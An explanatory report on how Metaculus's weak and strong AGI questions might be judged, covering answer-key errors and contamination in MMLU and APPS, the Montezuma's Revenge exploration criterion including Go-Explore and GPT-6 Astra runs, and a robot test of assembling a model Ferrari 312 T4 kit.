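
Mistakes in an exam's answer key lower the score of a system that answers correctly. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a system that always gives the true answer scores 95%. This makes a fixed pass mark harder to reach, because the system has to make up the lost points by scoring higher on the correctly keyed questions.

If a share *e* of the questions have faulty answer keys and the system gets no credit on them, its score is (1 − *e*) times its accuracy on the remaining questions. To reach 90%, it needs an accuracy of 0.9 / (1 − *e*) on those.

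| Share of questions with a faulty key | Highest score for a system that is always right | Accuracy on sound questions needed to score 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 95% | 94.7% |
| 6.5% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| 8% | 92% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 90% | 100% |

The 6.5% row is the realistic one for MMLU, since *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain an error. Annotators checked 5,700 of the questions by hand, using the original source where they could find it, and labelled each error by type. Some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, while others have several correct options, no correct option, or unclear wording. The researchers also tried to correct the dataset automatically and found this difficult even when they knew the type of each error.

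A good system would still score points on some of these questions. If two options are correct, it may happen to choose the one in the key, and it can often guess what an unclear question means. If it got a quarter of the faulty questions right, as random guessing would, the highest possible score would rise to about 95%, and the accuracy needed on sound questions would fall to 94.5%. On either assumption, a system must score several points above 90% on the sound questions to meet Barnett's threshold, but this is attainable.

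Error rates vary widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions that the annotators examined had some error. A system that answered every error-free question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 57% in that subject (43% from the error-free questions and 14% from the guesses), far below the 75% that the strong question once required in every subject.

Researchers have documented the opposite problem in APPS, whose test cases often accept incorrect programs. In the example above, a program that counted the papers with at least three citations would return the right h-index, 3. It would also pass every other test case in which that count equals the h-index. Given four papers with three citations each, it would return 4 instead of 3, but the tests would catch the error only if they included a case like that.

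The AlphaCode researchers inspected programs that had passed the APPS test cases and found that about 60% were wrong. The programs came from a small model that had made thousands of attempts, so the share would be much lower for a system that usually solves the problem, but it could still decide a close result. For example, a system that wrote correct programs for 85% of the problems would score 90% if the test cases missed a third of its wrong ones.

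Test cases can also reject correct programs, for instance when a problem has several valid answers but the checker accepts only one. No published audit seems to have measured how often this happens in APPS. If it affected 150 of the 3,000 interview-level test problems, a system would have to solve 2,700 of the other 2,850, or 94.7%, and if it affected more than 300, no system could pass honestly.

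### Questions that a model has already seen

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data, so the model can answer from memory. If it remembers half of the answers and has an 80% chance of getting each of the others right, it will score about 90%, compared with about 80% on new questions.

Questions from both of the strong question's exams could appear in a model's training data. MMLU's questions were on the open internet before students collected them, and the dataset has been public since 2020. *Proving the Coding Interview* (2025) notes that APPS was largely scraped from practice websites and that each problem comes with correct solutions. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of ideas for forecasting questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that OpenAI may not have kept benchmark questions, or close variants, out of GPT-4's training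 data. In that case, GPT-4's scores would be weak evidence of its intelligence.

Companies can reduce the problem. For the exams in its GPT-4 report, OpenAI looked for questions that had appeared in the training data, scored the model again without them, and reported the lower of the two results. This search can find copied questions, but it may miss a reworded question or a forum thread that discusses the answer.

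Rewording the test is another check. *WinoWhat* paraphrased every sentence in the Winogrande validation set, and every model it tested did worse on the paraphrases. It also searched training data for the original sentences and concluded that memorisation explained little of the models' scores. The models apparently relied on how the sentences were phrased, which also makes a high score weaker evidence of common sense.

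A system that reasons well shouldn't reproduce mistakes in an answer key. If 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty, a score of 98% would be more suspicious than impressive, because the system would have agreed with the key on most of the questions where the key is wrong or unclear.

The current wording of the two Metaculus questions does little to guard against this. The weak question requires a "robust" Winograd test, and the answers to Winogrande's final test set are private. But researchers usually report scores on the validation set, whose answers are public, and the criterion doesn't specify which set to use.

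The SAT criterion requires an exam from about 2015 to 2020. Every qualifying exam is therefore older than any current model, and testers can't use a newer one to make sure it wasn't in the training data. The strong question names two fixed public datasets and has no condition about training data.

### The limit of ten SAT exams

As a safeguard, Aguirre at first allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Metaculus' original text allowed training on other mathematics problems if they were "arguably distinct" from SAT exams. The limit is similar to the 100 hours of play that the weak question allows for its video game, since both require a system to learn from roughly as much practice as a dedicated person might get.

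The limit was still in Metaculus' text in March 2023, and a forecaster quoted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-2024. A copy from February 2026 omits it, ending the criterion at "images of the exam pages". The limit was probably removed after mid-2024. There seems to be no public explanation for the change, or any record of whether Aguirre or the Metaculus staff made it.

The most likely reason is that nobody could check the limit. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of web text, which almost certainly includes more than ten SAT exams, and they don't publish all of their training data. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* assumed that all current language models had seen SAT questions, and that no company would remove them just to satisfy a Metaculus criterion. It is also unclear what a company would have to remove, because thousands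 of web pages discuss single SAT questions and Aguirre never specified how many of those make up an exam.

The change made the criterion far easier to meet. Under the old wording, a model with a perfect score could still fail to qualify unless its developer had filtered the training data and vouched for the result. Without the limit, GPT-4 had very probably reached the required standard in 2023. A forecaster who had read the old wording carefully would have expected the limit alone to cause a long delay, and should have moved her date earlier when it was removed.

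Before the limit was removed, one forecaster wrote on the forum that they would be very upset to lose a long-range forecast because somebody changed the limit. They also argued that a system that needs masses of examples to do well is less general for that reason. This is a reasonable argument, and the current wording no longer reflects it. But nobody outside the company could verify the limit, so keeping it would have left the question open indefinitely or left administrators to take a developer's word.

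### The 75% floor in every subject

The strong question used to require at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average. Manifold's copy still has both conditions, and Manifold started in late 2021, so the 75% minimum was still in place then or later. A copy from February 2026 has only the average, as does Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which reproduces the page as of 15 March 2026. Again, there seems to be no public explanation and no record of who made the change.

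The strong question had already changed at least once before that, so the list people quote as Barnett's 2020 question is at least partly a later revision. The question opened in August 2020, but APPS was published in May 2021, so the programming criterion can't have been in the original text. The MMLU paper came out in September 2020, so Barnett probably added that criterion later too.

Removing the floor allows a system to pass while guessing at random in an entire subject. It would score about 25% there but still average 90% if it scored 91.2% across the other 56 subjects. With the floor, it would have failed regardless of its other scores.

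How much easier the criterion became without the 75% floor for each subject depends on the errors in the answer key. If the virology figures are even roughly right, a system that answered every question correctly would have scored below 75% in that subject, and a system could have passed only by learning the key's mistakes. The floor was meant to test breadth, but it made the result depend on the least reliable subject. That would have been a good reason to remove it, though Metaculus may equally have done so because companies usually publish only their average score.

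Another Metaculus question may show the effect of the floor. *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) opened five weeks after the strong question and is also about MMLU. It was still open in November 2025, with a median of 5 January 2026 from 91 forecasters, although OpenAI had reported an average above 90% the year before. The simplest explanation is that the question requires more than a high average, perhaps the same floor, but Metaculus may just have been slow to resolve it.

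### Passing exams without general intelligence

Models have passed most of these exams, but few people would say this produced AGI. Winogrande is the clearest case. Its creators designed it because models had beaten the earlier test without common sense, and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* concludes that models then beat Winogrande with little progress in common-sense reasoning. The paper also notes that many of Winogrande's sentences aren't true Winograd schemas, so passing may have been easier than intended.

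Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU and APPS, has moved to a broader standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), on which he is lead author, scores systems on many separate mental abilities and puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Both models do well on knowledge but lose most heavily on basic abilities such as storing new long-term memories. An exam hardly tests this kind of memory because everything the candidate needs to remember from the session is on the page.

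Neither Aguirre nor Barnett claimed that any one exam was enough. Each exam rules out some narrow systems. UNICORN could fill in Winogrande's blanks but could not have taken the SAT from a photograph, and a program that solves only coding problems would fail MMLU. A single system has to pass all the exams, which is much harder to dismiss as a trick. These individual scores don't show whether any system has done so.

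Combining the exams with other tests answers the charge that the exams are worthless only if the other tests cover what the exams miss. In the strong question, MMLU is the only direct test of professional expertise. If a system can score 90% without being able to do the work of a lawyer or a psychologist, the robot and programming tests will not show it. The two-hour conversation might, but only if one of the judges knew the field and asked about it.

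## The Montezuma's Revenge criterion

The weak question's last criterion requires a system to learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and to explore all 24 rooms, on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. No published run seems to have met all of these conditions. An AI model got well into the game in September 2026, but whether that run counts depends on how one reads several phrases in the criterion.

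### Why the game is hard for machines

The player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through a pyramid of rooms, each filling the screen. He climbs ladders, avoids enemies and collects keys that open doors elsewhere. The rewards are many steps apart, according to The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* (2018).

Researchers have mostly used Atari games to test reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The reward is usually the game's score. An untrained program starts by pressing buttons at random, and in most Atari games it soon scores a few points by accident and can learn from them.

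In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come from a key on the far side of the first room, and the player usually loses a life after a mistake on the way. If reaching the key took ten correct choices in a row, and a random player got each one right a third of the time, it would reach the key about once in 59,000 attempts. It would learn nothing from the failed attempts because they all score zero. Researchers call such rewards sparse. A robot searching for survivors after a disaster would have the same difficulty, since it might search for hours before finding anyone.

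DQN, a DeepMind program that did well on many Atari games in 2015, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge (Carlson, 2026, *TopoExplore*). By 2018 the best program averaged 11,347 points, and it had finished the first level in only one of ten tries. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported these figures and announced a much better method from Uber's AI laboratory.

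Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, returns to it, makes a short series of random moves, and adds any new places to the archive. Because it returns before it explores, it doesn't have to reach that place by luck again. It averaged more than 400,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and one run reached level 159. The game has only three distinct levels, and the levels after the third are almost identical.

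Machines had therefore beaten the game more than a year before Aguirre opened the weak question. His criterion is difficult because of its conditions, and a blog post by Irpan (2018) shows how much they matter. When Go-Explore used only a shrunken image of the screen to tell places apart, it scored about 35,000 points, roughly three times the previous record. The scores in the millions relied on information specific to the game, such as Joe's position and room.

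### What 100 hours of play amounts to

An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, so 100 hours of play is 100 × 3,600 × 60, or 21.6 million frames. Research papers usually give a program's experience in frames, which can be compared directly with this figure. Some instead count "steps", the actions a program chooses, typically once every four frames.

The best recent figures come from Carlson, who in July 2026 published results for Go-Explore with a budget of 60 million frames per run. In the 50 runs that Carlson compared with a new method, Go-Explore reached the last of the first level's 24 rooms 62% of the time. The median successful run took 42 million frames (10.5 million steps), or about 194 hours of play. Mistaking steps for frames would give 49 hours and wrongly suggest that Go-Explore had easily met the limit.

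About 31 of the 50 runs reached the last room, roughly 16 of them within 194 hours. Some of these may have finished within 100 hours, but a typical run needed at least twice as long. Go-Explore usually found its fifth room after about a million frames, or less than five hours, and spent most of its time on the harder rooms. Carlson's own method, which favours exploring around places that the program has surrounded but not entered, reached the fifth room in about three hours but was no faster at reaching the last one.

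| System | What it did | Frames | Hours of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question's limit | Explore all 24 rooms | 21.6 million | 100 |
| Go-Explore in Carlson's runs | Reached the last room (median of the successful runs) | 42 million | 194 |
| Original Go-Explore, with knowledge of the game | Finished the first level | 57.6 million | 267 |
| Carlson's method, both phases | Explored, then trained a program to play | 100 million | 463 |
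| Agent57 (DeepMind, 2020) | Learned to score well on 57 Atari games | Tens of billions | More than 46,000 |

Agent57's figure is equivalent to at least five years of continuous play, so when Aguirre set the weak question's limit in 2020, the usual approach needed far more play than the limit allowed.

### Saved games and recorded moves

The 194 hours also leave out the time an ordinary player would spend getting back to a place, because Carlson's version of Go-Explore returns there by restoring a saved copy of the game. Each attempt then lasts at most 400 frames, or under seven seconds. If the place were five minutes into the game, a player who had to walk back would use 18,000 frames before exploring anything, so each attempt would take 46 times as many frames.

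The criterion doesn't mention saved games, but its wording suggests that they aren't allowed. The standard controls are a joystick and a button, and the Atari cartridge had no way to save. The phrase "real-time play" also suggests play that a person could do at a console. On this reading, if a run restores saved states, the time it would have taken to play back to each one counts towards the total, which puts Go-Explore's result far over 100 hours.

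Go-Explore has two other advantages in these runs. It reads the room, Joe's position and the keys he holds from the game's memory, though the criterion allows "just visual inputs". It also produces only a list of button presses that worked once, in a version of the game where the same presses always have the same effect. Someone could visit every room by repeating the list without looking at the screen, which is hardly what "learn" means. A second phase of training turns the list into a program that can cope with small changes, and this brings Carlson's total to 100 million frames.

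A newer system comes closer to the conditions. Wayfarer, which Lintunen and Machado (2026) describe in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, learns from screen images in one continuous stream of play. It has three parts that train together:

- One part finds features of the game that change slowly and that the player can influence, such as which region Joe is in.
- Another part learns skills that change those features, such as crossing a room or descending a ladder.
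- The third part learns when to use a skill and when to press a single button, so as to earn the most points.

Skills help because they reduce the number of choices a player has to get right. If two skills are enough to reach the first key, and a random player picks each one correctly a third of the time, the player will succeed on average once in nine attempts instead of once in 59,000.

Lintunen and Machado claim that Wayfarer has the best results so far among agents of its kind on ten difficult Atari games, with some of the largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge. This comparison with other agents doesn't establish that Wayfarer can find all 24 rooms in 100 hours. Even if it could, the weak question wouldn't resolve unless the same system could also hold a conversation and take the SAT.

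### Why finishing a level is not enough

Most reports about the game give a score or a level, neither of which measures how many rooms the player entered. In Carlson's runs, the room that the program most often found last was a dead end on the edge of the pyramid. A player can finish the level without entering that room. Aguirre's criterion is about exploring, so the player must also visit rooms that aren't needed to win.

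A player could also enter all 24 rooms, lose every life and never finish the level. The criterion has no minimum score and doesn't specify whether the rooms must be visited in a single game. A player would start again many times over 100 hours, and the aim is to learn the game, so counting rooms across all attempts seems more natural.

The criterion is also ambiguous for a player who gets past the first level. Later levels reuse the layout, so the player could skip a room on level 1 and enter its counterpart on level 2. A generous judge might count the skipped room as explored.

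### The GPT-6 Astra run

In September 2026 Joey Krug posted a video of GPT-6 Astra reaching the third level of Montezuma's Revenge. Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was released early that month. Unlike Go-Explore, it is a general-purpose system that can also converse and take exams. Krug doubted whether the run met the detailed requirements of the weak question.

He had good reason to, because reaching level 3 means finishing two levels, and neither requires the player to enter every room. Nobody seems to have published a count of the rooms Astra visited, in that run or a later one, though anyone with a complete recording and a map could count them in an evening. The weak question was still open in early December.

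The other conditions are harder to check because they depend on what the model knew beforehand and on its harness, the software that supplies its inputs and manages its memory and tools. No detailed public description of Krug's harness seems to exist. Developers have described the harnesses used in two other Astra game runs, though, and those details show what a judge would need to find out.

The word "learn" is the hardest to apply. The game is more than 40 years old, and maps and walkthroughs are all over the internet, so Astra has almost certainly read some. A player who already knows where the keys are has much less to explore. The criterion doesn't forbid this. Aguirre limited the number of SAT exams in the training data in Metaculus' original text, but he set no limit on material about the game. He may not have thought of it, since the programs that played Atari games in 2020 generally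 didn't read anything.

AI Impacts' *Atari early* met a similar problem in assessing an earlier prediction that AI would play Atari games with "no game specific knowledge", a phrase it found somewhat ambiguous. A simple check for Astra would be to ask the model to draw the game's map before it starts. If it can, the run mostly shows that it can carry out a plan it already had. Rearranging the rooms would be a stronger test, though the game would no longer be quite the one the criterion names.

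A language model seems to learn while it plays, even though its weights stay fixed, because what it finds out goes into its notes and the record of the session. Some people would also object that this isn't learning, but the objection seems weak, since a person who plays with a notebook is still learning and the criterion doesn't specify where the knowledge has to be stored.

There is good evidence that Astra can learn games it hasn't read about. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games, some of which its organisers keep private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its earlier reasoning. However, the games are turn-based, so they show that Astra can work out rules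 but not that it can time a jump.

The phrase "real-time" leaves unclear whether the game may pause while the model thinks. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze describes a harness that paused Portal, a 3D puzzle game, until Astra had decided on its next moves. The run took about 24 hours, but the video is about two hours long without the pauses. Astra used its tools 3,336 times, or once every 26 seconds on average. In Montezuma's Revenge, more than 1,500 frames would go by in that time without pauses, and the player's character, Joe, would die long before the next move.

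The exact phrase is "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". "Equivalent" was probably meant for reinforcement learning programs, which often run the game faster than normal or play many copies at once. It converts their frames into the time a person would have needed, so the limit applies to time in the game. On that reading, pauses are allowed. But they remove much of the difficulty, because a player who can stop before every jump doesn't need quick reactions. A judge who thinks the game is partly a test of reactions could reasonably refuse to count the run.

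The "just visual inputs" condition is easier to apply. The Portal harness sent Astra its character's position as well as screenshots, and a harness that did the same for Montezuma's Revenge would break the rule. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* reports that the model completed that game's first area in 40 minutes without seeing any images. It read the messages that the server sent, looked up the tasks in the server's own files and used those files to plot its routes. The same approach to Montezuma's Revenge would clearly fail Aguirre's test.

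Tools that don't supply information about the game are harder to judge. A notebook replaces human memory, and the criterion doesn't forbid one. Astra could write a short program to press the buttons on exactly the right frame. The presses would still go through the standard controls, and the program would be the model's own work, so the wording seems to allow it. If a person had written the program, it would be much harder to credit the model with learning to play.

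### What forecasters expected of the game

Metaculus' original text links to a "closely-related question", probably *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), the only known Metaculus question on the game that predates the weak question. When it closed to forecasts in August 2018, the estimate was June 2019. Uber announced Go-Explore three months later, so if its scores counted as competency, the estimate was about seven months too late.

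Later forecasters instead overestimated progress. Two Metaculus questions from 2021 asked for the highest score by a program without built-in knowledge of the game. The median forecast was about 81,000 points for January 2022 in *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) and about 1.08 million for February 2023 in *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021). Both questions resolved at 43,791, so the record had not changed between the two dates, and the second forecast was about 25 times too high.

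AI as a whole improved a great deal in those years, so researchers had most likely lost interest in the game. Lack of interest could also affect the weak question, because the date on which a system passes depends partly on whether anyone runs the test properly, and companies gain little from having their newest model play a game from 1984.

Forecasts on another Metaculus question are hard to reconcile with those on the weak AGI question. *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about a system that learns the game in under 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, a 200th of the weak question's budget. In a copy from November 2025, its median was 29 April 2026, about a year and a half before the weak question's median at the time, October 2027. If the two groups of forecasters had agreed, they would have expected another of the weak question's requirements to cause the delay.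 But only 62 people had forecast the 30-minute question, some of their forecasts may have been old, and playing the game doesn't necessarily mean finding every room.

### Whether the criterion is arbitrary

The choice of this game largely reflects when Aguirre wrote the question. In the late 2010s, Montezuma's Revenge was famous as the Atari game that reinforcement learning couldn't handle, and MIT Technology Review's *Uber has cracked two classic '80s video games* (2018) called it and Pitfall! a big headache for AI. Language models learn from text that keys open doors, so sparse rewards are less of a problem for them, but they have trouble seeing ladders and skulls and timing their moves. A test designed around one technology's weakness may be easy or hard for another for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

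whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post that treats this as the only criterion still unmet, argues that OpenAI's Operator had already satisfied it in spirit. Operator was an early AI agent that used a computer by looking at the screen. The blogger had it play a simplified platform game, and it worked out what most of the objects did and adjusted its strategy after mistakes. Its main problem was that it couldn't see itself moving up a ladder, so it kept stepping off.

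The experiment is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. The game was far smaller than Montezuma's Revenge, the blogger had made its graphics easier for Operator to recognise, and Operator finished only after he had told it several times what was going wrong. Aguirre asked for a system that can play from the screen, which includes seeing what is on it, so poor vision matters even though it differs from poor reasoning.

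The best argument for keeping the criterion is that it is the only one in either bundle that restricts how much practice a system may have, now that the limit on SAT exams is gone. The exams test what a system already knows. A person can learn an unfamiliar game in an afternoon. According to AI Impacts, the human players whose scores researchers compared with those of Atari programs had two hours of practice, so 100 hours is a generous allowance. A system that needs thousands of hours lacks people's ability to learn quickly, however well it does in exams.

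The weakness in this argument is that the game is famous, so a model that has read the walkthroughs can pass without learning much. A new game would avoid this for a while. The programmer and blogger vjeux has offered $10,000 for an AI that can beat Gambonanza, a game he finished in about two hours on his first try, without any prior knowledge of it. His test is close to what Aguirre's criterion was meant to measure, but it will have the same weakness once players post guides online.

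## The model car criterion

The strong question tests how a system handles real objects, whereas the weak question tests how it acts in a video game. In Barnett's robot test, the system must assemble a model Ferrari 312 T4 (a 1979 Formula One car), or the equivalent, without help, to show "general robotic capabilities". It may use any "appropriate actuators", the motors and grippers a robot uses to move things. There seems to be no public record of a robot attempting the kit. Robots in 2026 can do some of the individual steps, but no demonstration comes close to the length or variety of the whole job.

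### The kit

DeAgostini released the kit in 2014 as a partwork, a model sold in instalments. Scalemates' *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979* lists Centauria and Agora Models as later sellers. Agora Models' *1979 Ferrari 312 T4* lists about 450 parts, mostly metal with plastic details. The finished car is 55 cm long and weighs 2.65 kg.

The manual, Agora Models' *The Legendary 1970s F1 Ferrari*, has twelve booklets covering 112 stages of four pages each, or about 450 pages. Four of the booklets cover 35 stages in 264 numbered steps, which suggests more than 800 steps for the whole car. A few steps are optional, such as painting the seat to make it look worn.

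One stage is only a guide to the screws. Agora Models lists 16 types, the smallest 1.7 mm thick and 3 mm long. Three more types appear near the end of the build. Types J and N have the same size, colour and round head but different threads, because J cuts its own groove in plastic and N goes into a threaded hole in metal.

The engine also has 13 thin ignition leads. The builder widens the end of each lead with a cocktail stick, going no deeper than 2 mm, then pushes on a cap and uses tweezers to route the lead to its own pin. The sponsors' logos are decals that the builder soaks in warm water, slides into place and leaves for several hours to dry. Other steps require a knife, a file, abrasive paper and several kinds of glue.

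Nobody seems to have published a build time for the Ferrari. DRIVEN Car Guide's *Pagani Utopia replica model takes over 30 hours to build* cites the manufacturer's 30-hour estimate for a similar 1:8 kit with 556 pieces. The Ferrari probably takes about as long, not counting drying time.

In *Deaugostini ( Centauria ) Ferrari 312T4*, the hobbyist spirot (2021) found the wheels hardest because the rubber was so stiff. He needed a lot of force and some heat to get the suspension screws in, and the joints were still loose. The manual's steps for the front suspension don't mention heat, so a robot would have to improvise as he did.

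### What robots can do so far

A builder has to read the diagrams, find and grip small parts, drive screws, notice and undo mistakes, and keep track of the work for many hours. Robots are much better at some of these tasks than at others.

Much of the manual's information is in photographs, with captions such as "as shown". In *Manual2Skill* (2025), an AI model reads the pictures in a furniture manual and works out which parts join together and in what order. Other software estimates where each part should go and moves the robot arms to assemble the furniture.

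*JARVIS* (2026) tests whether general-purpose AI models can build complete objects from picture instructions, using simulated LEGO bricks. Each model gets a picture manual and a camera view from above, and writes short programs that move a robot arm. Across nine models, the average score was 7.9 out of 100 with basic tools and 14.7 with ready-made skills for grasping and placing bricks. Scores fell as the tasks got longer. With the ready-made skills, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 22 on the easy tasks, which average two or three bricks, and 10 on the hard ones, which average about ten.

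These scores are low even though the marking is lenient. For part of the score, a brick counts as placed if it ends up within 5 cm of its target, which on the Ferrari would be nearly a fifth of the car's width.

Robots are better at gripping and inserting small parts, at least when they have practised on the same parts. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes robots that use a key, lace a shoe and put earphones in their case. Most were three to five times slower than a person, and none had shown the same skill on unfamiliar objects.

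Driving screws was a clear gap in that review. The closest thing to assembling IKEA furniture was a Berkeley robot that held planks in position while a person drove every screw. Factory machines drive screws, but people program them to repeat the same movement. The Ferrari requires a system to choose among 19 types of screw, pick up one that may be 3 mm long, and drive it into a part it has just put in place.

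The evidence on precise work has improved since the review came out in February 2026. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes robots that sort tiny pins, cut zip ties and push graphics cards into their slots. AI agents wrote the control code, tried it on real robots and revised it after failures. The reported success rate is 99%, but this allows up to eight attempts at each subtask. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44% of attempts would reach 99% within eight tries.

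A robot can retry inserting a graphics card that didn't go in, but retrying won't fix a torn decal or a stripped screw hole, so the robot also has to notice problems before they do damage. The Ferrari manual helps by showing a photograph of the correct result at the end of most stages. In *JARVIS*, the models had trouble correcting their mistakes even with new images and feedback after each attempt.

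Some mistakes show up much later, and the manual also requires the builder to take apart finished work. In stage 106, according to Agora Models, the builder removes the rear wing and shock absorbers, fits a new support and puts the shock absorbers back, referring back to stage 75 if necessary. A robot therefore needs a record of what it has done and where it has put things.

Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* reports a claim by the French company Gobano Robotics that its robot autonomously folded towels for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate. Unlike a badly folded towel, which has no effect on the next one, a crooked intake manifold in the model Ferrari's engine would cause problems in several later stages of assembly.

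The longest recent assembly job with a published success rate is in *FurnitureVLA* (2026), in which two robot arms assemble full-size furniture in tasks of up to seven subtasks. Average success in simulation was 80%, compared with 48% for earlier methods. On the hardest task, a real robot did 16% worse than the simulated one. The system had learned from demonstrations of this kind of assembly, so it wasn't working out an unfamiliar job from a manual.

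### Language models in control of robots

In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested how well language models without robotics training can control a robot. It gave several models a simulated arm and kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models directed the arm's hand themselves, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks.

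The researchers gave the models a cursor that they could move over the camera image to look up what object was at that point and how far away it was. This raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks.

The models also did much better when they supervised a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. But on familiar tasks, every model did worse than the policy alone, because the model overrode the policy's good suggestions. On three new tasks that the policy could never complete alone, only Mythos Preview succeeded a significant share of the time. The new tasks are more relevant to the Ferrari, since few robots will have practised building it.

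One of the experiments is relevant to the hours of work that the kit requires. Berman and colleagues deleted most of each model's record of its actions during a task, keeping only the first ten turns and the most recent ones, and only one model did significantly worse. The models were apparently relying on their last few actions, which may be enough to move a plate but not to remember in stage 106 how stage 75 went. Companies have released stronger models since July, so these results probably understate what models can do now.

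The table compares the main demonstrations with the car.

| Demonstration | Length of the job | Success | Help or preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley shelf, in Rivière and Denain | One simple shelf | No rate given | A person drives all the screws |
| Nvidia's robots, in HotHardware | Single operations | 99% with up to eight attempts each | AI agents revise the code through trials on real robots |
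| *FurnitureVLA* | Up to seven subtasks | 80% in simulation | Training on demonstrations of furniture assembly |
| *JARVIS* | 1 to 29 bricks | Average score of 14.7 out of 100 | Simulation with ready-made movement skills |
| Direct control, in Berman and colleagues | Moving one or a few objects | 0% to 5.5% | Simulation that pauses while the model thinks |
| Gobano's robot, in Popular Science | 18 hours of towels | 99.5%, by the company's account | Robot built for this task |
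| Ferrari 312 T4 | More than 800 steps | One satisfactory build | None |

### How errors add up over 800 steps

A robot can have a high success rate on each step and still rarely finish the whole car. If it gets each of 800 steps right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the model, it will finish about one car in 3,000. If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its rate of uncorrected errors falls to one step in 1,000, and it will finish 45% of its cars. So a robot that makes mistakes fairly often could still pass if it is good at fixing them, which is the ability with the weakest evidence.

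The calculation is too harsh in one way, since many mistakes would leave a car that still looks fine. As with the conversation test, one success is also enough, however many attempts came before it. A robot that finishes one car in ten would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven tries. At the Pagani's price of about £880, seven kits would cost about £6,000, a small sum for an AI company.

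The criterion also has no time limit. According to Rivière and Denain, robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, so a system would need between four and twelve days of continuous work to do a job that takes a person 30 hours, and it would still pass.

### What would count as the equivalent

Barnett allowed the system to build the equivalent of the Ferrari model, and also accepted a "sufficiently similar" demonstration. Another large car kit, such as the Pagani, would clearly qualify. For anything else, the answer depends on what makes the Ferrari hard. A big LEGO set might do if it is the number of parts, but much of the Ferrari's difficulty comes from its variety, whereas LEGO bricks all join in the same way, without tools or glue.

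Generalist's *The Robots Build Now, Too* announces a robot that can look at a small LEGO structure and build a copy. The robot would be a weak candidate for meeting the criterion even if the structure were larger, because it copies an object instead of following instructions and the company is describing its own test.

Furniture is a closer equivalent to the model car because assembling it can involve screws, tools and a manual, though it takes far fewer steps. In 2018, a robot in Singapore put together a flat-pack chair in under nine minutes, after more than eleven minutes of planning. The lead researcher told the Financial Express, in *Wow! This novel robot can assemble ‘build-it-yourself’ furniture*, that this had taken "considerable engineering effort". People had worked out the steps for that chair in advance, which doesn't fit well with "general robotic capabilities". Zewe (2026), in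 *Robot, make me a chair*, describes a newer MIT system that designs a chair from a spoken or typed request and then assembles it. This system is more flexible, but it builds its own simple design from prefabricated components, so it avoids the difficulty of following somebody else's plan.

The most plausible substitute would be assembling a desktop computer from a box of parts. The task involves small screws, tight connectors and flexible cables, and it is easy to tell whether the finished machine works. As of February, Rivière and Denain knew of no robot that had even tried to connect all the cables inside a PC case. Nvidia's robots have since installed graphics cards, one step of the assembly. On a fair reading, no existing demonstration is long enough to count as equivalent to the Ferrari.

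The word "satisfactorily" is less of a problem than it looks, because the manual's photographs provide a standard for each stage and human builders don't meet it perfectly. The builder spirot called his finished car "pretty accurate" despite its loose suspension, so a robot's car with a slightly crooked decal should pass too.

The phrase "appropriate actuators" is more troublesome. It could cover a pair of ordinary robot arms, or a machine designed for this one kit, with a feeder for every type of screw and a clamp for every part. The second machine would need very little intelligence. Barnett's demand for general capabilities and human-readable instructions suggests that he wanted to exclude it. But he didn't limit practice on the kit, as Aguirre limited play of Montezuma's Revenge to 100 hours, and one successful build can't show whether the robot could build anything else.

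### Whether robotics belongs in the definition

Manifold's copy of the strong question includes no reason for the robot test. The test is likely there because "general" intelligence usually means the range of things people can do, and people do a great deal with their hands. Popular Science describes Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec: machines tend to be good at things people find hard and bad at things people find easy. A bundle of only exams and conversation would leave out most of what machines do badly.

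The model car test also has a practical advantage over the exams, because it has no answer key that an AI system could memorise or that could contain errors. The system may well have read the Ferrari manual during training, but remembering it is not enough to fit an injector into place.

The usual objection is that the test measures hardware as much as intelligence. A person who loses the use of their hands is no less intelligent, and a highly intelligent system with clumsy grippers would fail. Berman and colleagues' results support this objection. A model's score depended as much on the robot's body and the control method as on the model itself, and the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate fivefold without any change to the model.

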